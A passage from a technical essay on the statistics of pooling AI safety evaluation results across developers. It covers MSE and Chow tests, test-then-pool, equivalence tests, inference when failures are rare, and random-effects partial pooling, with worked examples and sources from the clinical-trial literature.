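### Sharing only some of the coefficients

Theorem 2.5 covers the case where developers share only some coefficients. The test is the same except that it uses only the variation in the shared features that a developer's site-specific features can't predict. Zhou has published code for both versions.

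The break-even gap is larger when less of the variation in language is usable. Suppose each developer has 30 trials, the noise variance is 1.56, and they pool the effect of Swahili but keep separate intercepts. If half of each suite is in Swahili, the break-even gap is 0.64 points on the ten-point harm scale. If only 3 of the 30 prompts are in Swahili, it is 1.07. A balanced suite has a similar problem if its Swahili prompts mostly come with long conversations. If each developer also keeps a separate coefficient for the number of turns, and language and turns have a correlation of 0.8, only 36% of the variation in language is usable and the gap is again 1.07.

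The theorem applies only to the MSE of the shared coefficients. Each developer then estimates its separate coefficients, holding the shared ones fixed. Zhou and colleagues argue that a better shared estimate will also improve the separate estimates, but the test doesn't check this. With this arrangement, developers can give separate coefficients to features found in only one test suite.

### What the pooled estimate has to improve

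Econometricians had studied the same trade-off half a century earlier. In *Validating linear restrictions in linear regression models with general error structure*, Holzmann, Min and Czado (2006) credit Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace (1968) with observing that a regression with a false restriction can have a lower MSE than one without it. Requiring two developers to have equal coefficients is such a restriction. Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace showed that the restricted regression is at least as good when the noncentrality is at most 1, and they built a test of this condition from the ordinary F statistic. Zhou and colleagues reach the same threshold but do not cite them.

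The strict 1968 criterion requires the pooled estimate to be at least as accurate for every coefficient and every weighted sum of coefficients, such as the predicted score for a ten-turn conversation in Swahili. Under this criterion, λ ≤ 1 is necessary as well as sufficient. The test also uses a noncentral F distribution to account for having to estimate the noise variance. In the worked example, with 54 degrees of freedom for the noise, the critical F is about 3.6, so the test still doesn't reject pooling at the observed F of 3.0.

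Many developers would not need pooling to improve every weighted sum. In *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, Wallace (1972) objected that the standard F test does not capture the trade-off between bias and variance. He proposed two weaker criteria, one based on the total squared error over all coefficients and the other on the accuracy of the predicted outcomes.

The prediction criterion compares the expected squared error of the predicted scores, summed over both developers' trials. If the noise variance σ² is the same for both developers, separate regressions estimate 2k coefficients and have a total prediction variance of 2kσ². The combined regression estimates only k coefficients, which reduces the variance to kσ² but adds a squared bias of δ′Hδ. It therefore predicts better when δ′Hδ < kσ², or equivalently λ < k. *Operational Techniques and Tables for Making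 Weak MSE Tests* (Goodnight and Wallace, 1972) gives critical values for testing this condition. Its tables list the noncentrality as k/2 because older papers define it with an extra factor of one half.

| Null hypothesis in the worked example | Largest λ it allows | Critical F |
|---|---|---|
| The coefficients are equal | 0 | 2.8 |
| Pooling improves every weighted sum of coefficients | 1 | 3.6 |
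| Pooling improves the predicted scores on average | 3 | 5.1 |

The observed F of 3.0 rejects only the hypothesis of equal coefficients. Developers should agree on a criterion before they see F, since afterwards they could pick one to justify either decision. The prediction criterion adds up error across both developers, so if their mixes of prompts differ, pooling could reduce accuracy for one of them even as the total error falls.

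In general, no single threshold for λ determines whether pooling lowers total error over the coefficients. Yancey, Judge and Bock (1973), in *Wallace's Weak Mean Square Error Criterion for Testing Linear Restrictions in Regression*, improved on Wallace's sufficient condition by splitting the drop in variance into components, one for each independent direction in which the coefficients could differ. Pooling is sure to help if λ is below the total divided by the largest component, and sure to hurt if λ is above the total divided by the smallest. Between these limits, whether pooling helps depends on the direction of the true difference, which the developers don't know. If three components are equal, both limits are 3, so there is no uncertain range. If they are in the ratio 4:4:1, the limits are 2.25 and 9.

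These results, like the Chow test, assume independent noise with constant variance. *Weaker MSE criteria and tests for linear restrictions in regression models* (1977) extends the strict and weaker tests to correlated noise with unequal variances, if the sample is large and the analyst has a consistent estimate of its covariance matrix. This extension is the closest support in this literature for applying the MSE test to logistic coefficients using W.

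### Simulations and the Alzheimer's data

Zhou and colleagues checked their test on artificial data from two sites with three positively correlated features. They drew the first site's coefficients at random between 0 and 4 and added 0.1 to each to get the second site's. The noise variance was 3 at the first site and 0.5 at the second. They tried nine sample sizes, from 16 to 4,096 per site, and repeated each 100 times.

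Pooling lowered the first site's MSE most at the smallest sample sizes, as the theory predicts. The test usually accepted pooling in small samples and almost always rejected it in the largest ones. The true difference was 0.1 throughout, which is negligible next to the error of a regression on 16 observations but large next to that of a regression on 4,096.

The sufficient condition is also much stricter than necessary in this design. From the stated variances and correlations, λ reaches 1 at about 58 observations per site, but pooling still lowers total error up to about 525, where λ is 9. The variance components are in the ratio 4:4:1, and an equal shift in all three coefficients lies in the direction of the smallest component, which is the most favourable case for pooling. At 512 observations per site, where pooling roughly breaks even, the test would reject pooling about half the time.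 A shift in another direction would bring the break-even point much closer to the test's threshold.

A second simulation added five features whose coefficients differed between the sites by as much as 1, and each site kept its own values for them. The results for the three shared coefficients followed the same pattern. Neither simulation used a pass-or-fail outcome.

The Alzheimer's data are a harder test because nobody knows the true coefficients. The protein measurements from the large study (318 people) and from Wisconsin (156) were not directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues used 81 people of matching ages from each site to find a transformation that brought the distribution of Wisconsin's measurements close to the large study's.

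They then fitted regressions to part of the large study, with and without the Wisconsin data, and measured how well each predicted the remaining people in the large study. After the transformation, the test accepted pooling about 95% of the time. Without it, the test rejected pooling at a high rate that rose quickly with sample size. The prediction errors broadly matched these decisions. Adding the transformed data helped when the training part of the large study was smaller than the Wisconsin sample, and made little difference when it was larger. The researchers saw the same trends when they used equal numbers from each site.

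This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of datasets. The researchers measured prediction error, whereas the theorem concerns error in the coefficients. The result also depends on the alignment step, which came before the test and used individual measurements from both sites. In the same data, the decision was mostly against pooling until the researchers corrected how one site's measurements related to the other's, and mostly in favor afterward.

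The paper also covers regressions with more features than observations, where ordinary least squares fails. Its method, a sparse multi-task Lasso, penalises non-zero coefficients so that most features drop out, and lets sites keep different features. In simulations with four sites, 150 observations per site and 400 features, a data-driven choice of the penalty gave the lowest prediction error when the sites shared few features, and was competitive when they shared most. After selecting features this way, the analyst can apply a test like the one for ordinary regression. Developers who record only a few features per trial do not need this extension.

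### Testing first and pooling afterwards

The break-even rule compares always pooling with never pooling. A developer that pools only if a test does not reject gets an estimate with a different MSE. *Properties of Some Preliminary Test Estimators in Regression* (Bock, Yancey and Judge, 1972) derives this MSE for the general linear model. When the true difference is zero, testing first gives a lower MSE than never pooling. As the difference grows, the MSE rises above that of never pooling, peaks, and then falls back towards it as the test rejects more often.

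Suppose there is only one coefficient, and each developer's own estimate of it has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Under a normal approximation, each developer's typical error, in percentage points, is as follows.

| True gap | Never pool | Always pool | Pool unless the Chow test rejects | Pool unless the MSE test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
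| 11 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Both tests protect developers against very large differences. They do worst at intermediate gaps, which are large enough to cause serious bias but which the tests often miss. The MSE test accepts pooling more readily than the Chow test, so it lowers error more when the models are alike and raises it more at a gap of 11 points. Testing first also has a lower break-even gap than pooling outright. For one coefficient, Bock and colleagues' bounds put the break-even gap for testing first between 0.71 and 1 standard error of the difference. With the table's figures, it is about 3.5 points for the Chow test and 3.9 for the MSE test, compared with 4.2 for pooling outright.

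No critical value is best in every case, because the best choice depends on the true difference, which is unknown. Roehrig (1984), in *Optimal Critical Regions for Pre-Test Estimators Using a Bayes Risk Criterion*, notes that a developer should always pool if the true difference is smaller than its standard error and never pool if it is larger. He therefore starts from what the analyst believes about the difference before seeing the data. If this belief is a normal distribution centered on zero, developers should pool when its standard deviation is smaller than the standard error of the difference and otherwise keep their results separate, regardless of the difference they observe.

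Suppose A and B expect their models' failure rates to differ by about 3 points in either direction. With 100 prompts each, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so they should pool, but with 1,000 prompts each it falls to 1.3 points and they should keep their estimates separate. The rule depends on how accurate their expectation is, and a very large observed gap would be a reason to doubt that expectation. Roehrig adds that a compromise between the pooled and separate estimates would be better than either.

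Holzmann and colleagues object to the MSE test for a different reason: even a large p-value does not show that the restricted regression is true. Their null hypothesis is instead that the restriction is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance, and the analyst adopts the restriction only after rejecting that hypothesis. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Collaborative Prediction* that merging datasets lowers the total prediction error if and only if a weighted distance between the true coefficients is below a multiple of the noise variance. Their algorithm is similarly cautious and merges datasets only when the estimates satisfy this condition with a margin for sampling error.

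The guarantee behind that margin requires knowing how the features are distributed, so Kim and colleagues offer a practical version that has no guarantee and is tuned on held-out data. In simulations with identical coefficients, where merging was the right choice, their method chose correctly 83% of the time, while comparing the observed losses of the merged and separate regressions was correct only 17% of the time. When the coefficients differed enough to make merging harmful, the loss comparison was correct 81% of the time and their method 73%. The practical version uses the individual observations, so it is less suitable for developers who want to exchange only summary statistics.

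Small evaluations can rarely meet a reversed burden of proof, although reversing it is attractive for safety results because a misleading pooled figure could make a dangerous model look acceptable. If the tolerance is the break-even gap and the test is at the 5% level, two developers could pool a single coefficient only if their estimates were within about a tenth of a standard error of each other. With 100 prompts each and failure rates near 10%, they would need identical failure counts, which two models with the same true rate would produce less than 10% of the time.

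## What the tests can show with few prompts and rare failures

If a test doesn't reject pooling, the developers' coefficients may be close, or the developers may have run too few prompts to show how far apart they are. How informative the result is depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects pooling when the coefficients differ. Developers can estimate the power in advance from their sample sizes and a rough guess at the failure rate.

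### How often harmful pooling gets through

Suppose again that A and B have 100 prompts each and failure rates near 10%, so the standard error of the difference between their observed rates is 4.2 percentage points. The Chow test rejects equality when the difference is above 1.96 standard errors, or 8.3 points. The MSE test rejects pooling only when it is above 2.65 standard errors, or 11.2 points.

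Let d be the true gap divided by the standard error of the difference, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Then:

chance that the MSE test allows pooling = Φ(2.65 − d) − Φ(−2.65 − d)

MSE with pooling ÷ MSE without = (1 + d²)/2

If the true gap is 8.5 points, or two standard errors, pooling makes the mean squared error 2.5 times as large, and the test allows pooling 74% of the time. For the Chow test, the formula uses 1.96 instead of 2.65.

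| True gap in points | MSE with pooling ÷ MSE without | Chow test allows pooling | MSE test allows pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 95% | 99% |
| 4.2 | 1.0 | 83% | 95% |
| 8.5 | 2.5 | 48% | 74% |
| 12.7 | 5.0 | 15% | 36% |

These figures use a normal approximation with a known standard error. Real failure counts are whole numbers, and developers have to estimate the standard error, so the true percentages will differ somewhat.

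The MSE test blocks helpful pooling at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 17% for the Chow test, but it allows much more harmful pooling.

Adding prompts increases the MSE test's power, but slowly. For a fixed true gap, the noncentrality λ grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Pooling raises the error once λ exceeds 1, but the test rejects pooling only half the time when λ is 7, and 80% of the time when λ is about 12. With a gap of 8.5 points, pooling raises the error once each developer has more than 25 prompts, but the test needs about 300 prompts from each to reject pooling 80% of the time.

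The tests need many more prompts when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that an ordinary two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model to have 80% power to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, pooling the results of two such models raises the error once each has more than about 600 prompts, but the MSE test needs about 7,200 prompts per model to reject pooling 80% of the time.

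Testing several coefficients together can reduce the test's power. When λ is 4, the MSE test allows pooling 74% of the time with one coefficient and 79% of the time with three. The high acceptance rate in Zhou and colleagues' small-sample simulations is weak evidence that the test works, because a test with little power accepts pooling in most cases anyway.

### Putting the burden of proof on similarity

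Holzmann and colleagues use a form of equivalence test, in which developers pool only after rejecting the hypothesis that the true gap is at least as large as some margin. Romano's *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses* (2005) describes the most powerful such test for a normally distributed estimate with known variance.

An equivalence test with the break-even gap as its margin passes only if the observed gap is under 0.103 standard errors. Two developers with identical true rates would pass with probability 2Φ(0.103) − 1, or 8%, and any real difference makes passing less likely.

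*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a more common procedure, two one-sided tests. One test has to show that the gap is below the margin, and the other that it is above minus the margin. At the 5% level, the size of the observed gap must therefore be less than the margin minus 1.645 standard errors. If the margin is one standard error, this limit is negative, so the procedure can never find equivalence. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021) notes more generally that the optimal test is more powerful than two one-sided tests, particularly in small samples.

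Running more prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the break-even margin shrinks with the standard error. The margin is 4.2 points with 100 prompts each, 1.3 points with 1,000 and 0.4 points with 10,000, and the power is at most 8% in every case. Choosing a useful margin requires judging what size of difference matters.

Medical researchers also have to choose a margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm back pain scale, where the margin can be 9 mm because patients say they feel slightly better after a change of that size. For a developer, the corresponding threshold is the smallest error in its estimated failure rate that would change a decision. When two developers pool equal samples, each one's estimate shifts on average by half the true gap between their failure rates. A developer that can tolerate 2 percentage points of bias should therefore set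 the margin at 4 points.

With failure rates near 10%, two developers would each need about 960 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap between their rates is under 4 points, even if their true rates were identical. With that many prompts, each developer's own standard error is just under 1 point and pooling would reduce it only to 0.7, so developers with enough data to establish equivalence have little left to gain from pooling. With 100 prompts each, the smallest margin they would have the same 80% chance of establishing is 12.4 points, which is larger than the failure rate.

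Margins from other fields may not suit failure rates. *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023) describes margins of 0.25 or 0.30 standard deviations for clinical trials. Two normal distributions that far apart overlap by about 90%. A pass-or-fail outcome with a 10% failure rate has a standard deviation of 30 points, so these margins would be 7.5 and 9 points. At a 1% failure rate, the smaller margin would be 2.5 points, more than twice the failure rate. Developers also have to set the margin as a fixed number in advance, because *re:Linde et al. (2021)* warns that an equivalence test is invalid if its margin depends on the observed standard deviation.

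The approach extends to several coefficients. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) measures the distance between two sets of logistic coefficients in the same way as the Wald statistic W, but finds equivalence only when that distance is in the bottom 5% of the noncentral chi-squared distribution for a true difference at the margin. This is effectively the MSE test with the burden of proof reversed. With three coefficients and a margin of λ = 1, the statistic would have to be below about 0.5, but it was 9.0 in the worked example with 30 trials per developer.

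*Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters* (2019) instead tests whether the largest difference in any single coefficient is below the margin. This version may suit developers better because they can state the margin in the coefficients' units.

An equivalence test and a test of equality can both reject their null hypotheses on the same data. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) shows this for an equivalence version of the F test. Suppose two developers run 5,000 prompts each and their observed failure rates differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.6. They can conclude that their failure rates differ and that the difference is under 5 points. Pooling would still raise their MSE, since the break-even gap is 0.6 points. An equivalence test with a margin chosen by judgement limits the bias from pooling but doesn't show that pooling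 reduces error.

### Which mistake costs more

Wrongly pooling results can do much more damage than wrongly keeping them separate, because the error from pooling has no upper limit. Wrongly pooling also makes the worse model look safer.

In the earlier example, the true failure rates are 5% for A's model and 15% for B's, and the developers hold back any model with an estimated rate above 12%. With 100 prompts, B's model would pass about a quarter of the time on its own results, about 86% of the time on the pooled estimate, and more than half the time if the developers pooled only when the MSE test allowed it. Testing before pooling lowers the model's chance of passing, but that chance is still at least twice what it would be without pooling.

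Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L, where L is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. If L is 100 and the odds start out even, the evidence must cut them by a factor of at least 100. Kaur does not discuss pooling, but the same reasoning suggests that a high L calls for strong evidence of similarity before a pooled figure counts in favour of release.

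The MSE test's leniency is easier to accept when less depends on the result. For example, a developer might use a pooled estimate of the effect of Swahili only to decide where to write more prompts. If the estimate is wrong, the developer wastes some effort, and its next round of testing will probably reveal the mistake.

### When nobody sees a failure

Pooling is most tempting when failures are so rare that no developer has seen one. Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. If a model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, 520 independent prompts will produce no failures 59.4% of the time. A developer would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

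Kaur also compares two possible failure rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. This likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the result barely helps decide between the two rates.

If five developers each found no failures on 520 prompts and their models shared the same failure rate, they could treat the results as one run of 2,600 prompts with no failures. The same formulas apply, with 2,600 in place of 520.

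| | One clean suite | Five clean suites with a common failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failures if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio, 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 0.57% | 0.12% |

This is a real improvement but not a decisive one. A sixth suite would bring the chance of a clean result below 5%. Cutting the odds by a factor of 100 requires 9,204 prompts under Kaur's formula, or 18 suites of this size.

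Related prompts make the gain smaller. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction reduces 2,600 prompts to the equivalent of about 1,370 independent ones. Kaur calls this correction a rough guide when it is used to estimate the chance of a clean result.

The entire gain from pooling depends on the assumption that the models share a common failure rate. Suppose four of the models never fail and the fifth fails on 0.57% of prompts. The chance of seeing no failures in any of the five suites would be 5%, the same as if all five models failed on 0.12% of prompts. Without the assumption, the 95% upper bound for any one model is still 0.57%, however many failure-free results the other developers contribute.

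The same assumption can make a warning sign look reassuring. If one developer sees a single failure in 520 prompts, Kaur's likelihood ratio is 1.54, which favours the higher failure rate. If the other four suites have no failures and the developers pool all 2,600 prompts, the ratio is 0.54 and favours the lower rate, because a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be expected to fail two or three times. The pooled result is sound if all five models have the same failure rate, but otherwise it discounts the only sign that one of them is worse.

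The developers can't check the assumption if none of them sees a failure. F and W both become zero divided by zero. The likelihood-ratio statistic LR is zero however many prompts they ran, so a zero doesn't show that their failure rates match. Fisher's exact test, which uses the counts directly instead of a normal approximation, gives a p-value of 1. If two developers run 520 prompts each and one sees no failures, the other must see at least six before the difference is significant under Fisher's exact test. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer would expect about half a failure in 520 prompts.

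If neither model fails on any prompt, the results still limit the absolute difference between their failure rates. With 520 prompts per model and a uniform prior for each failure rate, the 95% Bayesian interval for the difference is about −0.6 to +0.6 percentage points. This would establish equivalence within a margin of 1 percentage point, but that margin is ten times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so the results don't rule out that one model fails many times as often as the other.

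Bowyer and colleagues compared several ways of computing an interval for the difference between two models when samples are small and have few failures. In their simulations, the usual normal interval contained the true difference far less often than it should. They also tested intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's exact test, which are guaranteed to contain the true value often enough but tend to be too wide. They recommend Bayesian intervals for both the difference and the odds ratio, which performed well at all the sample sizes they tried.

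Penalised methods add a term to the likelihood that keeps logistic coefficients finite even when a category has no failures. The best known is Firth's method. In a regression with only an intercept, it is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success to the data.

With Firth's method, developers can calculate W even when a suite produces no failures, but the result partly reflects the method's penalty. If one developer runs 100 prompts and another runs 2,000, and neither sees a failure, the method estimates failure rates of 0.5% and 0.025%, a twentyfold difference. Penalised and exact methods make the calculation possible, but they don't add evidence about whether the models are alike.

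### The estimate that remains after a test

When developers use a test to decide whether to pool, the ordinary confidence interval for whichever estimate they end up using doesn't account for the test. It is too narrow for two reasons.

First, if the developers pool, the interval allows for chance variation but not for bias. With 100 prompts each and failure rates near 10%, the pooled interval is about 30% narrower than A's own, and its centre differs from A's true rate by, on average, half the true gap between the developers. When the two estimates have equal variances and normal errors, their average is statistically independent of the difference between them, so the bias is just as large when the observed gap is small enough to pass the test. If the true gap is 8.5 percentage points, the pooled 95% interval contains A's true rate only 48% of the time.

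Second, the developers don't pool when their estimates are far apart, which is more likely when at least one estimate is unusually inaccurate. When the true rates are identical but the Chow test rejects equality by chance, A's own 95% interval contains the true rate only about 66% of the time.

Together, these effects reduce the overall coverage of a nominal 95% interval to 93.6% with the Chow test and 94.6% with the MSE test when the true rates are identical. When the true rates differ by 4.2 points, coverage is about 84% with the Chow test and 83% with the MSE test. At 8.5 points, it falls to 73% with the Chow test and 59% with the MSE test, which pools more often. A developer that reported such an interval for a safety threshold would substantially overstate its confidence.

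### What clinical trials found

Medical statisticians have studied this procedure under the name "test-then-pool". Researchers running a new trial want to add control patients from earlier trials to their own control group. They first test whether the old and new controls have equal response rates, and add the old ones unless the test rejects equality. For AI developers, the old controls correspond to another developer's results.

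*Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* (Viele, Berry and colleagues, 2014) examined a trial with 200 patients in each group and an earlier study in which 65 of 100 control patients responded. Pooling the two sets of controls outright reduced the mean squared error of the estimated control rate when the true rate in the new trial was between 58% and 73%. When the true rate was 80%, pooling raised the chance of declaring a useless treatment effective to nearly 20%, against a target of 2.5%, and that chance kept rising as the true rate moved further from the earlier study's 65%.

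Test-then-pool limited this error by dropping the earlier data when the gap was large, but did not eliminate the error. With a 10% significance level for the preliminary test, the researchers would still pool about 40% of the time if the true control rate was 75%. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022), a review of related methods, reports a simulation study in which test-then-pool inflated false positives by a limited amount that depended on the preliminary test's significance level.

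Viele and colleagues conclude that researchers can sometimes borrow data. Pooling can raise the false positive rate even if two trials are known to have identical true rates, because the earlier trial may have had an unusually low count by chance. A rule that never allowed any increase would therefore forbid all use of past data. They advise researchers to consider both how likely a harmful gap is and how much damage it would do.

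Yang, Liu and Evans (2026) are more critical in a later paper, *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool*, objecting that the usual test doesn't control the chance of wrongly merging different groups. An equivalence test does control it, but groups that pass may still differ slightly. They adjust the critical value of the final test to allow for this difference, and prove that the test's false positive rate is correct in large samples. Their method compares whole distributions as well as averages, but this adds nothing for pass-or-fail results because the failure rate determines the whole distribution.

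*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Li and colleagues that test-then-pool can produce too many false positives even when the groups are truly alike, unless researchers correct the significance level of the final test. The 93.6% coverage at a gap of zero has the same cause.

Developers who choose partners after seeing one another's failure rates also risk biasing the pooled estimate. Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, simulated researchers who choose among earlier trials after seeing their results. If three trials had control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, dropping the highest would make the rest look more consistent but lower the average from 20% to 17.5%. In simulations with test-then-pool and a new trial of 60 patients, the more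 flexible ways of choosing biased the estimated treatment effect by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Chiam and colleagues stress that a later test of compatibility cannot remove this bias.

With test-then-pool, a single response can also make the final estimate jump. In the example from Viele and colleagues, 109 responses among the 200 new controls lead researchers to pool them with the earlier study, and the estimated response rate is 58%. With 108 responses, they discard the earlier study and the estimate is 54%. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) criticises this all-or-nothing choice for ignoring how much the groups differ.

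The jump can be larger for AI developers with small samples. Suppose A sees 5 failures in 100 prompts and the developers apply the MSE test to the log odds. If B sees 17 failures in 100, the test allows pooling, and adding up the failures gives both models an estimated rate of 11%. If B sees 18, the test rejects pooling, and the estimates are 5% for A and 18% for B.

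## Partial pooling instead of a yes-or-no decision

Partial pooling avoids the sudden jumps of test-then-pool by moving every developer's estimate part of the way towards a common mean. Imprecise estimates move further, and all estimates move less when the developers differ a lot. Medical statisticians routinely combine trials in a similar way, using random-effects meta-analysis.

### How far each estimate moves

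The random-effects model has two levels, which Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, write as follows:

yⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, sⱼ²)

θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²)

The first line describes chance error: developer j's estimate yⱼ scatters around its true value θⱼ with standard error sⱼ. The second describes real differences: the true values scatter around a mean μ with between-developer variance τ². (This τ² is unrelated to the weight that Zhou and colleagues call τ².)

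Suppose μ and τ² are known, and a developer moves its estimate a fraction B of the way to μ. The variance of the result is (1 − B)²s², and the squared bias, averaged over developers, is B²τ². Their sum is smallest when

B = s²/(s² + τ²)

The mean squared error is then s²τ²/(s² + τ²). This is lower than both the error of a separate estimate, s², and the error from giving every developer the common mean, τ². If s and τ are both 3 percentage points, the typical error is 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 for separate estimates or the common mean.

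Full pooling and no pooling are the two extremes of this formula. If τ² is zero, B is 1 and every developer's estimate equals the common mean. As τ² grows, B approaches zero and each developer's estimate approaches its own unpooled value.

In practice the analyst has to estimate μ and τ². Suppose four developers run 100 prompts each and see 5, 8, 11 and 16 failures. The mean failure rate is 10%, so each standard error is about 3 points. The estimate of τ², which the next subsection explains, is 13, so τ is 3.6 points and B is 9/(9 + 13), or 41%.

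| Developer | Separate estimate | Partial pooling | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7.0% | 10% |
| B | 8% | 8.8% | 10% |
| C | 11% | 10.6% | 10% |
| D | 16% | 13.5% | 10% |

If the developers' sample sizes differ, the common mean weights each estimate by 1/(sⱼ² + τ²). With τ² at 13, a developer with 1,000 prompts gets only about 1.6 times the weight of one with 100, compared with ten times under full pooling. A small, carelessly built test suite can therefore shift the common mean substantially.

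### Measuring how much the developers differ

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances of the estimates from their weighted mean, each divided by its sampling variance:

Q = Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²/sⱼ²

If all k true values are equal, then in large samples Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is k − 1. In the example, Q is 66/9, or about 7.3, compared with a mean of 3 and a 5% critical value of 7.8 (p = 0.06).

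The standard simple estimator of τ² comes from DerSimonian and Laird (1986), in *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials*. They set Q equal to the value it would have on average for a given τ² and solved for τ²:

τ² = max{0, (Q − (k − 1))/(Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ)}, where wⱼ = 1/sⱼ²

In the example, this is (7.33 − 3)/(1/3) = 13. DerSimonian and Laird applied their method to eight published reviews of medical trials, most of which had pooled results without first checking that the treatment effects were similar. They found evidence of real differences in five of the nine sets of trials. They noted that τ² includes any bias in the studies. For developers, τ² would mix differences between models with differences between test methods.

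Other estimators are often better than DerSimonian and Laird's. Langan and colleagues (2018) compared nine estimators in simulations and confirmed that DerSimonian and Laird's gives estimates that are too low in some scenarios. Restricted maximum likelihood is a common alternative, which needs repeated calculation instead of a single formula.

I² expresses the same information as a percentage. It is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences and not from chance:

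I² = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s² is a typical sampling variance. With equal standard errors, I² is 1 − B, which is 59% in the example. The *Cochrane Handbook*, the standard guide to combining medical studies, gives rough bands for I² in its chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026). Up to 40% might not matter, 30% to 60% may be moderate and 50% to 90% may be substantial. The bands overlap because the importance of a given I² depends on the size of the effects and on how certain the figure is. I² also rises with sample size. If the developers' true rates varied just as much but each had run 1,000 prompts, I² would be 94%.

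### Why the Q test should not choose the model

Partial pooling should not be reserved for cases where the Q test rejects equality. Deeks and colleagues leave open much of the debate over fixed and random effects, but they write that the choice between them "should never be made on the basis of a statistical test for heterogeneity". Like the Chow and MSE tests, the Q test has little power when data are scarce, and with many studies it can detect differences too small to matter. Separate studies nearly always differ somewhat, so the result mostly depends on whether there were enough data to detect the difference.

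In the example of the four developers, Q is not significant, so a rule based on the test would give D the pooled figure of 10%. If D's model had failed once more, Q would be 8.6 (p = 0.04) and the same rule would give D its own figure of 17%. Under partial pooling, the extra failure would move D's estimate from 13.5% to 14.6%.

A random-effects analysis still needs careful reading. The confidence interval around its mean shows how well the analyst knows μ, not how much the developers vary. For the latter, Deeks and colleagues suggest a prediction interval, which gives the range where a new study's true value would probably lie:

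μ ± t × √(τ² + SE(μ)²)

The multiplier t has k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the four developers, the interval for a fifth runs from below zero to 24%, so the pooled figure provides almost no information about a model that nobody has tested. Deeks and colleagues recommend these intervals only when there are about five or more studies.

### Shrinkage and discounted evidence

Statisticians call this movement towards a mean shrinkage. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that when three or more quantities are estimated with normal errors of known and equal size, moving all the estimates towards a fixed point by a suitable amount lowers the expected total squared error. This holds whatever the true values are, so the result doesn't need the model's second line, which assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution.

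James–Stein needs at least four estimates to shrink them towards their own mean. It moves each estimate a fraction (k − 3)s²/Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)² of the way there. With equal standard errors, DerSimonian and Laird's estimator gives the same expression with k − 1 in place of k − 3. James–Stein would move the four developers' estimates only 14% of the way to the mean, compared with 41% for DerSimonian–Laird. With three developers, James–Stein would not move the estimates at all. Its guarantee also covers only the total error, so one developer's estimate can become less accurate while the others improve.

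A developer that cares only about its own model can treat other developers' results as outside evidence and discount them. A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the outside data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For failure counts, an a₀ of one third makes another developer's 100 prompts count as about 33.

With two developers, a power prior and partial pooling can give the same answer. If A's standard error is s₁ and B's is s₂, partial pooling gives B's result a weight of s₁²/(s₁² + s₂² + 2τ²) in A's estimate. The power prior gives it the same weight when a₀ = s₂²/(s₂² + 2τ²). If both standard errors and τ are 3 points, a₀ is one third and B's result has a weight of 25%, half its weight under full pooling.

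This formula also limits the weight of outside data. B's weight is greatest when τ² is zero, so A's own result always counts for at least as much as it would under full pooling. Röver and Friede (2020), in *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, prove that there is such a lower bound and conclude that worries about outside data overwhelming a study are largely unwarranted. The bound is reassuring for developers with suites of similar size, but less so for a developer with 20 prompts that joins three others with 1,000 each, because the guaranteed minimum weight of its own result is less than 1%.

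### How AI evaluators use these models

AI evaluators already use partial pooling to combine results across tasks, prompts or subgroups, but not results from different developers. Some of the studies below cover models from several companies, but in each of these one team analysed a common set of tests, so it did not have to establish whether separate test suites and graders were comparable.

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, is the most general. Luettgau and colleagues nest questions within subdomains, subdomains within domains and domains within models, and share information between adjacent levels. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all questions would mostly reflect reasoning, whereas the hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains.

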